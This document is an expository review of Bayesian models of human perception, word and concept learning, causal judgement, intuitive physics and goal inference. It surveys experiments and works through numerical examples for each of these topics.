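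Weiss and colleagues replaced the rules with the assumptions that visual measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero velocity. For movement along a single line, the estimated speed is the measured speed multiplied by *σ*ₚ² ÷ (*σ*ₚ² + *σ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *σ*ₚ that of the prior. If the measured speed is 10 units, the estimate is 8 when *σ* is half of *σ*ₚ and 5 when the two are equal. Low contrast makes the measurements less informative, which gives the prior more influence. A faint pattern should therefore look slower than a bold one moving at the same speed, and people report that it does. This effect may explain why drivers speed up in fog.

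For the narrow rhombus, a diagonal movement is slower than the true one and nearly as consistent with the edges. When contrast is low, the prior favouring slow movements leads the model to infer the diagonal one. The edges of a fat rhombus differ more in direction, so together they identify the true movement even when they are faint. Three people reported the direction of low-contrast rhombuses ranging from narrow to fat, and the model's predictions followed the gradual change in their answers.

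The model has one free parameter, the ratio of *σ* to *σ*ₚ, which the researchers adjusted by hand for each experiment. This gave them limited freedom, because no value of the ratio could make the model predict that people would see a narrow rhombus more accurately than a fat one, or a faint one more accurately than a bold one. The model also reproduced a range of published results on the apparent speed and direction of striped patterns. It was less accurate about exactly how apparent speed changes with contrast, until other researchers added measurements of how strong the contrast looked to each person.

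Weiss and colleagues assumed the slow-speed prior without direct evidence for it. Errors in judged speed alone cannot distinguish a strong prior from noisy measurements, because only their ratio affects the estimate. Stocker and Simoncelli (2005), in *Constraining a Bayesian Model of Human Visual Speed Perception*, refined the model to also account for how much a person's judgements vary from trial to trial, which narrows the possibilities. Even so, Rahnev and Denison list four later studies whose results challenge the slow-speed prior.

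### One cause or two

Averaging two cues makes sense only if they come from the same source. When a ventriloquist moves a puppet's mouth in time with speech, the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet, but this doesn't happen if the puppet is far away and its mouth is still. In *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) built an ideal observer model that infers both whether a sight and a sound share a cause and where each one is.

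The observer starts with a prior probability that a flash and a tone have a common cause, then uses Bayes' rule to update it based on how likely the sensed positions would be under one cause and under two. It estimates the tone's position twice, once by combining the tone with the flash using the rule for two cues, and once ignoring the flash. Its final answer is the average of these estimates, weighted by the probabilities of one cause and of two, respectively.

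Nineteen people saw brief flashes and heard brief tones at five positions, and reported where each seemed to be. The model, with four parameters, accounted for 97% of the variation in 250 averaged response frequencies. The fitted parameters were standard deviations of 2.1° for sight, 9.2° for hearing and 12.3° for a prior centred straight ahead, and a probability of 0.28 that the flash and tone had a common cause.

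With these values, the flash affects the estimate for the tone less when the two are further apart. If the observer registers the flash straight ahead and the tone 10° to the right, the probability of a common cause is about 31%. The estimate for the tone is then 4.6° to the right, compared with 6.4° without the flash, when only the prior pulls it towards the centre. If the observer registers the tone 20° to the right instead, the probability falls to about 14%, and the flash moves the estimate only from 12.8° to 11.2°.

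People showed the same pattern: the flash had proportionally less influence the further it was from the tone. A model that always combined the two cues explained only 56% of the variation in how far the flash pulled the tone. The model of Körding and colleagues also fitted better than two rivals that assumed nearby sights and sounds tend to go together but did not infer their causes. Its four parameters were fitted to the same data it was meant to explain, so the study compared models and did not test a prediction made in advance. Later researchers have extended the model to new tasks. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* applies it to how many flashes and beeps people perceive and when.

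### The dispute over optimality

Results like these led some researchers to describe human perception in general as close to optimal. Rahnev and Denison collected extensive evidence against this description from eight kinds of perceptual task. They reanalysed a study in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, over four sessions each. People significantly favoured one answer in 57 of the 68 sessions. Such biases can go unnoticed because they cancel out when researchers average over a group. Even trained doctors and airport screeners miss too many targets when the targets are rare. People searched for longer and found more targets after a practice block with frequent targets and feedback, so limited ability does not explain the misses.

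Their review also covers failures of cue combination. In one experiment on locating objects, people treated sight as more reliable than it was. In others, people did no better with two cues than with one. When people have to combine a series of items, they are much less accurate than sensory noise alone would make them, so some noise must arise after sensing, perhaps because the brain approximates the answer by sampling. Rahnev and Denison suspect that researchers underreport such failures because they usually expect optimal combination.

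Defenders of the ideal observer can offer explanations for many of these failures. People may not know how reliable an unfamiliar cue is. In one of the failures, for example, they judged the slant of a surface with a single finger, which they rarely do in daily life. They may also doubt that two cues belong together, as the model of flashes and tones allows, although many of the failures occurred when the cues nearly agreed. Or they may care about something besides accuracy, such as finishing quickly.

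Each of these replies changes the prior, the likelihood or the loss function in the model, and each could be right. But Rahnev and Denison object that almost any behaviour is optimal under some loss function, since it can include even boredom and the energy that the brain uses. They recommend that researchers test detailed models of how people reach their decisions instead of asking whether perception is optimal. Some leading Bayesian theorists have said that demonstrating optimality was never their aim, so they would not object to this. The experiment with the bars is useful on either view, because the researchers fixed the reliabilities before the test and the results could have contradicted the model.

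### Biases away from the prior

Some perceptual errors go in the opposite direction to the one a prior seems to imply. People see a nearly vertical line as more tilted than it is, even though vertical and horizontal lines are especially common in the world, so a prior should make the line look closer to vertical. Similarly, when a small object and a large one weigh the same, the small one feels heavier, even though people expect it to be lighter.

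Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient Coding Provides a Direct Link Between Prior and Likelihood*, explain the error with tilted lines by how the brain encodes the line before making any inference. A brain with a limited number of neurons does best to devote more of them to common stimuli, such as near-vertical lines. Its encoding is then like a ruler with finely spaced marks near vertical and widely spaced marks elsewhere. Suppose the brain's reading corresponds to a tilt of 10°, and noise could have moved it one mark in either direction. The mark nearer to vertical might be at 8° and the other at 14°. If the spacing matches how common each tilt is, these two tilts are equally probable, and their average is 11°. The best estimate is therefore further from vertical than the reading, even though the observer has used the prior correctly.

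In most Bayesian models of perception, the modeller can choose the prior and the likelihood separately, but in this theory both follow from how often each stimulus occurs in the world, which researchers can measure. Wei and Stocker found that the theory reproduced the known errors for tilted lines and matched how neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to different tilts. They developed the theory further in *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (2015), which argues that perception should often err away from the prior.

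The theory allows errors in both directions and predicts when each will occur. Noise inside the brain affects the reading on the uneven ruler and pushes the estimate away from common values. Blur in the picture enters before the ruler and spreads evenly in both directions, so the prior should pull the estimate towards common values. If the brain temporarily moves the ruler's finest marks to match what it has just seen, efficient coding may also explain why a vertical line looks tilted to the left after a person has stared at one tilted to the right. The size-weight illusion needs another explanation, since Rahnev and Denison count it among the illusions that are hard to reconcile with existing theories of optimal perception.

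### Whether people know how uncertain they are

All these models assume that people weight information by its true reliability. Direct evidence for this is mostly limited to vision, where studies found that people accurately estimated their own uncertainty when judging an object's position and detecting a change in its tilt. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested hearing and found that people underestimated their spatial and temporal uncertainty.

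Several causes can produce the same behaviour. Someone who points straight at the apparent source of a sound and ignores their prior knowledge of where it is likely to be may have precise hearing, or may have imprecise hearing and not realise it. A constant error in hearing could also cancel the effect of the prior. To separate these explanations, Hong and colleagues tested 13 people in four experiments and fitted a single model to all of each person's answers. The participants judged whether a flash or a sound came first and whether a sound was to the left or right of a flash, and they located flashes and sounds presented separately. They also located sounds that came with a flash and said whether the two had the same source. The variability of a person's answers indicates their actual uncertainty, while how far the answers shift towards the flash or the prior indicates how much uncertainty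 they assume.

The best-fitting models allowed people's assumed uncertainty to differ from their actual uncertainty. People typically acted as if they could locate sounds, and judge the timing of a sound relative to a flash, more precisely than they really could. This error can cancel the benefit of a second cue. Suppose sight has a standard deviation of 3° and hearing 9°, but the person assumes 6° for hearing. Sound then gets 20% of the weight when it should get 10%, and the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 3°, no better than sight alone. A researcher would record a failure to combine cues, although the person had combined them by the Bayesian rule using the wrong uncertainty for hearing.

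People still have some knowledge of how their uncertainty varies. Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott (2025), in *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments*, built models that take in sounds and produce a probability distribution over possible answers. When people located sounds or judged pitch, they were less confident about the sounds for which their answers varied more, and their confidence rose and fell across conditions with the models' confidence. This is compatible with the underestimates that Hong and colleagues found, because a person can know that one sound is harder to locate than another and still overestimate how well they can locate both.

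## Experiments on learning words, concepts and causes from few examples

In a typical experiment on learning from few examples, such as the number game, adults see one or more examples of an unfamiliar category and decide which other items belong to it. The category might be the objects that a made-up word refers to. Researchers then compare how often people accept each item with the probability the model assigns it. The most useful experiments change the examples in ways that the Bayesian model predicts will change people's answers and rival models predict will not.

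### The suspicious coincidence

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, studied how people work out how general a word is. If someone points to a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If the speaker then calls two more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings still fit. But if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be the same breed. The size principle formalises this intuition by favouring the smaller of two sets that both contain all the examples.

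For example, suppose there are four times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and the learner initially thinks "fep" is eight times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian". One Dalmatian example favours the narrower meaning by 4 to 1, which leaves "dog" ahead by 2 to 1, so a poodle has a 67% chance of being a fep. Three Dalmatian examples favour it by 4³, or 64 to 1, which puts "Dalmatian" ahead by 8 to 1 and lowers the poodle's chance to 11%.

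Two older kinds of theory do not predict this drop. If learners only eliminate meanings that conflict with the examples, the extra Dalmatians should make no difference, because they rule out no meanings that the first one allowed. If learners associate a word with the features that accompany it, they have no reason to prefer the features of Dalmatians to those of dogs in general, since both were present every time.

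Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 students to help a puppet who spoke another language. The students saw one or three pictures labelled with a new word, such as "fep", and picked out the other feps from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. After one example, they chose 76% of the pictures that matched it at the everyday level (other dogs, if the example was a Dalmatian). After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of those pictures. After three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91%. After three different animals, they extended the word to most of the other animals.

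Children aged three and four also narrowed their choices, from 40% to 6%, when the experimenter named three similar toys once each instead of naming one toy three times. They heard the word equally often in both cases, so they must have tracked the number of objects. The children were much less inclined than adults to extend a word from one Dalmatian to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the adults' preference for everyday categories may come from long experience of how people use words.

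The model's hypotheses were the branches of a tree that Xu and Tenenbaum built from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. Using ratings is better than making up the hypotheses by hand, but these ratings were not independent of the choices they helped to explain, because the students gave them after the word-learning task and were told to consider the same aspects of the objects that had mattered in that task.

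### Does the effect depend on how people see the examples?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected in *Learning Words* that ordinary perception and memory were enough to explain the effect. People who see three green peppers side by side can compare them closely and notice shared details, such as a dark patch near the stem. They may then reject peppers without the patch, without considering coincidence at all. If this is right, the effect should disappear when people see the peppers one at a time.

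With the pictures side by side, 19 adults chose 48% of the everyday-level matches after one example and 11% after three, much as in the original study. Another 20 adults saw the three examples in turn, for one second each, and the effect reversed. They chose 31% of the matches after one example and 53% after three. A final experiment used six examples, which should have made the coincidence far more suspicious, but people still generalised broadly. They chose 40% after one example and 52% after six, a difference that was not statistically significant.

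However, the experiments also differed in the order of their trials. When the examples appeared one at a time, the trials with several examples always came before those with one. Spencer and colleagues tested this order in two extra experiments with the pictures side by side. They concluded that it made no difference to the effect, but their figures suggest that it did. The gap between one example and three was only 8 percentage points in one experiment and 4 in the other, compared with 38 in their replication of the original.

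Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated the two factors in 12 experiments with 50 people each. Ten of the experiments were preregistered, meaning that the methods and analysis were fixed in advance. Lewis and Frank also varied whether trials of the same type came in a block and whether the same word was used again for the same kind of object. The table gives the effect sizes in standard deviations, and a negative value means the effect reversed.

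| Order of trials | Examples shown together | Examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One example first | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.24 to 1.43 |
| Three examples first | −0.04 to 0.02 | −0.43 to −0.18 |

The effect therefore still appears when people see the examples one at a time, but it disappears when the trials with three examples come first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have just seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth example, and so interpret its name narrowly. This explanation is incomplete, because the order mattered just as much when the later Dalmatian had a different name. The small reversal in the bottom right of the table also has no good explanation. Order cannot explain the result with children, because Xu and Tenenbaum tested separate groups of children with one example and with three.

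The dispute also led to a direct comparison of models. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues simulated populations of neurons in which the representations of nearby objects inhibit each other. The inhibition sharpens the representations, so the model generalises more narrowly from objects presented together. The model fitted the three experiments by Spencer and colleagues better than the Bayesian model did, and it reproduced the reversal, which the Bayesian model cannot do under any setting. The researchers adjusted their model by hand to fit two of the experiments, then predicted the third without further changes. But the reversal in the model results from timing, and Lewis and Frank found a large effect in the usual direction with the same timing and a different order.

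Xu and Tenenbaum also found that people generalised more broadly when they chose the extra examples themselves than when a knowledgeable teacher chose them. The Bayesian model predicts this, because examples that a learner picks are not a random sample of what the word covers. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their account, which relies on comparison between pictures, does not straightforwardly explain this finding.

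The effect is harder to find when people meet a word in separate situations, as they usually do outside the laboratory. *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings* reports that adults who met a word in several scenes, always with a Dalmatian, tended to think it meant "dog" even after five examples. Children did the same in *Spotting Dalmatians* (Wang and Trueswell, 2019), though some reached the narrower meaning when the experimenter added "It's a kind of dog."

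Learners can narrow a new word's meaning after one example if they also hear a contrasting word, whereas repeating the word with five examples often fails to have this effect. Choe and Papafragou (2023), in *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference*, taught adults a new word for a red apple. People normally took such a word to mean "apple", but this preference disappeared when they then saw a green apple with a different name. A green apple without a name had a weaker effect. Choe and Papafragou conclude that learners consider how specific the speaker is trying to be. A Bayesian model can account for this, but it needs a richer likelihood than the size principle, one that describes how speakers choose words as well as examples.

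### Judging whether one thing causes another

Someone who wants to know whether a fertiliser makes a plant flower can compare plants that received it with plants that did not. The simplest measure of the relationship is the difference rule:

Δ*P* = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

If 6 of 8 fertilised plants flower and 2 of 8 unfertilised ones do, Δ*P* is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which estimates how much difference the fertiliser makes. In *Structure and strength in causal induction* (2005), Griffiths and Tenenbaum argued that people are often judging instead whether there is any causal link at all.

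Their measure, causal support, compares two causal graphs. In graph 0, only background causes produce the effect, with an unknown strength *w*₀ between 0 and 1. Graph 1 adds an arrow from the candidate cause, with its own unknown strength *w*₁. When the candidate is present, the effect occurs unless both the background and the candidate fail to produce it, so its probability is

1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁)

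The learner calculates how probable the data are under each graph, averaging over all possible strengths, which are equally probable beforehand. Causal support is the logarithm of the ratio:

support = log [P(data | graph 1) ÷ P(data | graph 0)]

The difference rule and causal support disagree when the effect is equally common with and without the candidate cause. Suppose 8 plants are treated with fertiliser, 8 are not, and none flower. Under graph 0, the probability of this is the average of (1 − *w*₀)¹⁶, which is 1/17. Under graph 1, the fertiliser must also have failed eight times, which multiplies the probability by the average of (1 − *w*₁)⁸, or 1/9. The data therefore favour graph 0 by 9 to 1. If all 16 plants flower, the data provide very little evidence about the fertiliser, because the treated plants might have flowered anyway.

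| Treated plants that flower | Untreated plants that flower | Δ*P* | Probability of a link, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 58% |
| 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 10% |

Marc Buehner and Patricia Cheng had tested people with these proportions in 1997, using a different cover story. People's ratings of the cause fell as the effect became rarer, as causal support predicts, whereas the difference rule predicts the same rating in every row. Across all 15 combinations of proportions in that experiment, the ratings correlated at about 0.97 with causal support and 0.89 with Δ*P*.

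The result does not prove that people were judging whether a link exists. When every plant flowers, treated or not, someone asked how strongly the fertiliser works might choose a middling rating to express ignorance. But that rating would still depend on how informative the data are, which the difference rule does not reflect. The rule also gives the same answer however many cases there are. Δ*P* is 1 if one treated plant flowers and one untreated plant does not, and it is still 1 with eight of each. The odds in favour of a link, however, rise from 2 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1.

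People take the number of cases into account, but less than causal support implies. Lu and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian generic priors for causal learning*, replaced the assumption that all causal strengths are equally probable with a prior that favours few, strong causes. This brought the model closer to people's judgements of both how strong a cause is and whether it is a cause at all. People may therefore have an inductive bias towards expecting an effect to have few, strong causes.

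### Concepts as rules

A concept can also be a rule, such as "red and not square". Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues modelled concept learning as inference over such rules in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (2008). A small grammar builds these rules from features joined by "and", "or" and "not". Each extra piece requires another choice, so longer rules have lower priors. The likelihood allows for exceptions, so a rule that misclassifies an example loses probability without being ruled out.

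One of their tests used nine objects that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer had introduced in 1978. Each object has four two-valued features. Five objects belong to category A and four to category B. No single feature separates the categories, but two of the features each sort seven of the nine objects correctly. One exact rule puts an object in A if it has the A-like value on at least two of three particular features. Features appear six times when this rule is written out as three pairs (the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third).

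To see how length and accuracy trade off, suppose that each mention of a feature divides a rule's prior by 4 and each mistake divides its likelihood by 10. After one pass through the nine objects, a rule with one feature has made two mistakes, so its penalty is 4 × 10² = 400. The exact rule mentions features six times and makes no mistakes, so its penalty is 4⁶ = 4,096, and the simple rule is about ten times as probable. After a second pass, the simple rule has made four mistakes and its penalty is 40,000. The exact rule's penalty is unchanged, so it is now about ten times as probable. A learner who follows this model starts with a rough rule and moves to a complicated one only after seeing enough exceptions.

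The model also explains why people who see a new object with the A-like value on every feature put it in A more readily than some of the A objects they studied. The new object satisfies all the leading rules, while some of the studied objects are exceptions to at least one. Averaging over several rules therefore produces graded answers, even though such answers seem to suggest that people compare objects with a typical member of the category instead of using rules.

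A person often answers as though they had settled on a single rule. Goodman and colleagues could account for this by assuming that each person samples one or a few rules from the posterior. Their model also predicted people's answers for objects with seven features. Models that compare each new object with remembered examples also fit the group averages on the nine-object set well, so we cannot tell from those averages whether people use rules.

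### Characters as programs

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) extended this approach to handwriting in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Their model, Bayesian program learning, represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from simple movements, and positions its start in relation to the earlier strokes. A final step adds the variation between one person's drawing of the character and another's, or between repeated drawings by the same person. The model learned from 30 alphabets which movements and arrangements are common. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it searched for the programs most likely to have produced the image.

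In the main test, people and models saw one drawing of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet, drawn by someone else. People made errors on 4.5% of trials and the program model on 3.3%, compared with 8.0% for the best neural network in the study. The model could also draw new versions of a character from a single image. Judges trying to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison with neural networks was uneven because the program model had learned from recordings of pen movements and the networks only from finished images.

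Neural networks have since overtaken both people and the program model at recognition. *The Omniglot challenge*, a 2019 progress review by the same researchers, reported an error rate of 1.5% for a network that was trained on a larger set of characters and compares two images through a series of glimpses. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (Boutin and colleagues, 2023) found that image-generating networks had begun to close the gap with people in drawing new versions of a single example, although people's drawings were still more original and easier to recognise. The 2015 study is still evidence that knowledge of how people draw is enough to learn a character from one example, but the later networks show that a learner can recognise new characters without explicit programs.

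### From answers to mental steps

Experiments on generalisation are good evidence of people's inductive biases, such as the expectations that words name everyday categories and that effects have few causes. They are much weaker evidence of the learning process, because a learner could reach the same answer by weighing thousands of hypotheses or by adjusting a single guess. Researchers can find out more about this process by observing how answers change as examples arrive.

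The order of examples can affect what people learn from them. In exact Bayesian inference, a random sample gives the same posterior in any order, because the product of the likelihoods is the same. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Thaker and colleagues in which people saw seven numbers one after another. When the sequence began 30, 31, 33 and continued with 24, 21, 36 and 39, people tended to stay with "numbers around 30". When 31 came near the end, they settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception. Early examples had more influence than later ones, and the difference grew when people had to remember other numbers at the same time.

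Piriyakulkij and colleagues explain this with a model that keeps only a limited number of hypotheses at a time. Each hypothesis is a short description in ordinary language paired with a computer program that carries it out. Shorter descriptions have higher priors, and running the program shows how well the hypothesis fits the examples. When a new example arrives, a large language model generates revisions of the current hypotheses, and Bayes' rule then reweights them. Early examples have a lasting influence because new hypotheses are revisions of old ones. Reducing the number of hypotheses from 70 to 20 reproduced the effect of burdening people's memory.

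The same approach reduces the search that learning a program seems to require. In an earlier study by Rule and colleagues, people learned 250 procedures for turning one list of numbers into another. The model in that study considered up to 500,000 programs after each example, far more than a person plausibly could. The new model considered five, yet its accuracy across the 250 procedures matched people's more closely. It also did well at a game called Zendo, in which players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven rounds of their own experiments, people judged eight new arrangements. Giving the model more computation improved its match with their judgements up to a point, then worsened it.

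These results favour a process that revises a few hypotheses over one that computes the full posterior. They do not show where the hypotheses come from. The language model was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so its suggestions reflect many human inductive biases. Its success does not explain how people acquire those biases.

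## Experiments on judging physical events and other people's goals

In an example from *Inferring Mass In Complex Scenes* (2016), someone sees a forklift start to tip as it lifts a container and concludes that the container is heavy. For poker chips, a short formula gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. There is no such formula for a tipping forklift, but an observer could estimate the likelihood by imagining several lifts with a heavy container and several with a light one, varying the details. If the forklift tips in eight of ten imagined lifts with the heavy container and in one of ten with the light one, and the two were equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability that the container is heavy is 8 ÷ (8 + 1), or about 89%.

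The observer uses a generative model to predict what would happen under each hypothesis, then compares the predictions with what did happen. The same method works for other people's behaviour, where the hypotheses are goals and the model describes how a person with each goal would act.

### Will the tower fall?

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people have something like the physics engine of a video game, a program that updates objects' positions in small time steps using approximate rules for gravity, friction and collisions. Because people do not see exactly where each object is, they would run the simulation several times from slightly different starting positions and treat the outcomes as samples.

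In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall, judging each tower six times. Before each run, the model shifted the blocks at random and added a small random push. Its prediction was the average share of blocks that fell. The model fitted people's ratings best when the shifts had a standard deviation of 20% of a block's shorter side and the pushes were about as strong as a light tap.

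With this noise, the model's answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92. Without it, the simulation gave the physically correct outcome, and the correlation was only 0.64. One tower stayed standing, but almost any small shift would have brought it down. The noisy model predicted that it would fall, and people rated it among the least stable. The participants saw the true outcome after each answer, but this taught them little, since ten other people who got no feedback gave very similar ratings.

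Battaglia and colleagues chose the noise to fit the ratings, whereas Ernst and Banks had measured it separately in the bar experiment. The later experiments are a harder test because they kept most of the fitted values and changed the task. When people judged which way a tower would fall, their average answer was within 45° of the model's for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, the model's correlation with ratings of whether the tower would fall was 0.80, compared with 0.63 for a version that ignored weight. In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. The model's correlation with their judgments was 0.89, or 0.68 if it ignored obstacles on the table. Rules based on visible features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks, did worse in every experiment.

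The variation in people's answers suggested that they ran only about three to seven simulations per judgement. That few is often enough to identify the more likely outcome. For example, if a tower has a 70% chance of falling in each simulation, it will fall in at least three out of five simulations about 84% of the time.

### Judgements that no consistent simulation would produce

*Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020) looked for the conjunction fallacy in judgments about physical scenes. People commit this fallacy when they rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone, and psychologists had long known of it from verbal problems. People who judge probability by imagining a scene many times and counting the outcomes should never make this error, because the runs in which a ball is hit and then lands on grass cannot outnumber the runs in which it lands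 on grass.

Sixty people watched clips in which a pink ball dropped towards a hole in a field while a cannonball flew towards it. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. People saw each important scene twice. One time they estimated the chance that the pink ball would end up on the grass, and the other time they estimated the chance that the cannonball would hit the pink ball and the pink ball would then end up on the grass. The average estimates were 37% for the ball ending up on the grass and 45% for it being hit and then ending up on the grass.

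People might have misread the second question as "if the cannonball hits, how likely is the grass?", and the correct answer to that question can be higher. A second experiment with 180 people therefore compared three wordings, one of which asked how likely it was "that both will happen". The difference was about 7 percentage points overall, and the wording had no detectable effect on it. In a third experiment, the difference was 10 points for two balls flying out of tubes, 4 for a ball that might bounce off a backstop, and 5 for a picture of a tower with one block of unknown weight. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found the error in only some new kinds of scene.

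These results cannot be explained by people running only a few simulations. Someone who ran a separate five simulations for each question might give inconsistent answers by chance, but such errors would cancel out over many people and scenes. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports other failures that a faithful simulation would avoid: people often lose track of which object is which, and they predict events in the wrong order.

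### Simulating only part of a scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept that the error is real and explain it by what people leave out. The question about both events mentions the cannonball, so people simulate it. The question about the grass does not, so people sometimes imagine the pink ball falling as if the cannonball were not there. If they include the cannonball with probability *s*, their estimate for the grass is

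P(grass) = *s* × [P(hit) × P(grass | hit) + P(miss) × P(grass | miss)] + (1 − *s*) × P(grass | miss)

Suppose the pink ball starts above the hole and the cannonball has a 60% chance of hitting the ball. The ball has an 80% chance of landing on the grass after a hit and a 5% chance after a miss. The probability that the cannonball hits the ball and the ball lands on the grass is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the correct probability that the ball lands on the grass is 50%. Someone who includes the cannonball 87% of the time will on average estimate the probability of landing on the grass as 0.87 × 0.50 + 0.13 × 0.05, or about 44%, which is below their estimate for both events.

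Bass and colleagues had 60 people judge each of these probabilities separately for 15 scenes, which left *s* as the only free parameter, with a best-fitting value of 0.87. Across all the scenes, people rated both events together about 6 points less likely than the ball reaching the grass, as they should. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated both events together 9 points more likely. The model predicts this pattern because leaving out the cannonball matters most when the ball needs a hit to reach the grass. The predicted and observed differences between the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91.

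The model was less accurate about the size of the differences. Its typical error was 13 points, and for some starting positions people committed the fallacy where the model predicted little or none. The still towers are also harder to explain this way, because judging whether a tower will stand already involves every block. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues also mention the possibility that people combine the results of their simulations in a biased way.

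Partial simulation saves effort but makes the theory harder to refute. Bass and colleagues do not explain how people decide which objects are relevant, so a theorist who has seen the data could account for almost any error by choosing which objects to leave out of the simulation.

### Working backwards from a path to a goal

An observer can infer a person's goal by assuming that people act fairly efficiently, working out how probable the person's path would be under each possible goal, and applying Bayes' rule. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, call this inverse planning because the observer reasons from actions to a goal, whereas a planner starts with a goal and chooses actions.

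Suppose a woman is crossing a yard to door A or door B, which are equally probable beforehand. A wall divides the yard, and she can go round it or through a gap. The distances are:

| Destination | Round the wall | Through the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Door A | 10 m | 12 m |
| Door B | 14 m | 10 m |

She usually takes the shorter route, but not always. A common way to express this is to make the probability of a route proportional to e^(−*β* × length), where a higher *β* means that she keeps more strictly to the shortest route. If *β* is 0.5 per metre, the probability that she goes round the wall is

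- e^(−5) ÷ (e^(−5) + e^(−6)) = 73% if she wants door A
- e^(−7) ÷ (e^(−7) + e^(−5)) = 12% if she wants door B.

If she goes round, the posterior probability of A is 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.12), or about 86%, because going round would have been a 4-metre detour on the way to B. If the gap had been closed, she would have gone round in either case, and the probability of A would have stayed at 50%. Going round is therefore evidence about her goal only if she could have gone through the gap instead.

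Baker and colleagues' model makes this calculation for every step on a grid. In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots, described as aliens, move through simple mazes with three labelled goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Participants took account of routes the alien had not used. When it had gone round a wall instead of through its gap, and its latest step fitted A and B equally well, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B.

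The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning against a simple rule. In the first version the alien has one fixed goal, in the second it can change its goal, and in the third it can make one stop on the way. The rule assumes that the alien is heading wherever its latest step points. A second experiment showed 16 other people a longer stretch of the path and asked what the alien's goal had been at an earlier moment. In a third, 23 people saw an alien's past paths and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlations with people's ratings in held-out data.

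| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model. The two made similar predictions for most of the mazes, because an alien that heads straight for its goal also points at it. The main evidence for inverse planning in this experiment comes from the few trials in which the latest step was ambiguous and people relied on the earlier path.

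The third experiment separates the models more clearly. A commuter who passes the same out-of-the-way corner from several starting points probably has a reason to go there, whereas a single detour may just be wandering. People made this kind of inference about the aliens. The model with stops does too, because a stop has a low prior probability but makes repeated detours much more probable. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, while the model with changing goals attributes each detour to a change of goal and so predicts more of them.

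No single model fitted people's ratings best in every experiment. In each one, the best-fitting model was also the one that made the aliens' paths most probable, so Baker and colleagues suggest that people also infer what kind of goals the aliens have. They offered this explanation after seeing the results. The experiments don't show how people make these inferences. People may have a theory of how others act, or they may use their own planning abilities to imagine what they would do in the other person's place.

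### Costs and rewards

Knowing a person's goal does not show how much they want it. In *The naïve utility calculus* (2016), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that people expect others to choose the action with the highest utility, meaning its reward minus its cost. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. If the walk has a cost of 3 units and the machine's coffee is worth 2, the café's coffee must be worth more than 5 to this colleague. Using the machine would have been less informative, because the colleague might still prefer the café's coffee, but not by enough to justify the walk.

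Costs also differ between people, and an observer often has to infer them along with the rewards. Someone who walks round a muddy field to visit a friend must value the visit more than the effort of the longer walk, and must mind the mud more than the extra distance. *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions* tested such inferences by having people watch agents cross complex scenes. The model that inferred both costs and rewards fitted people's answers better than simple goal-inference models.

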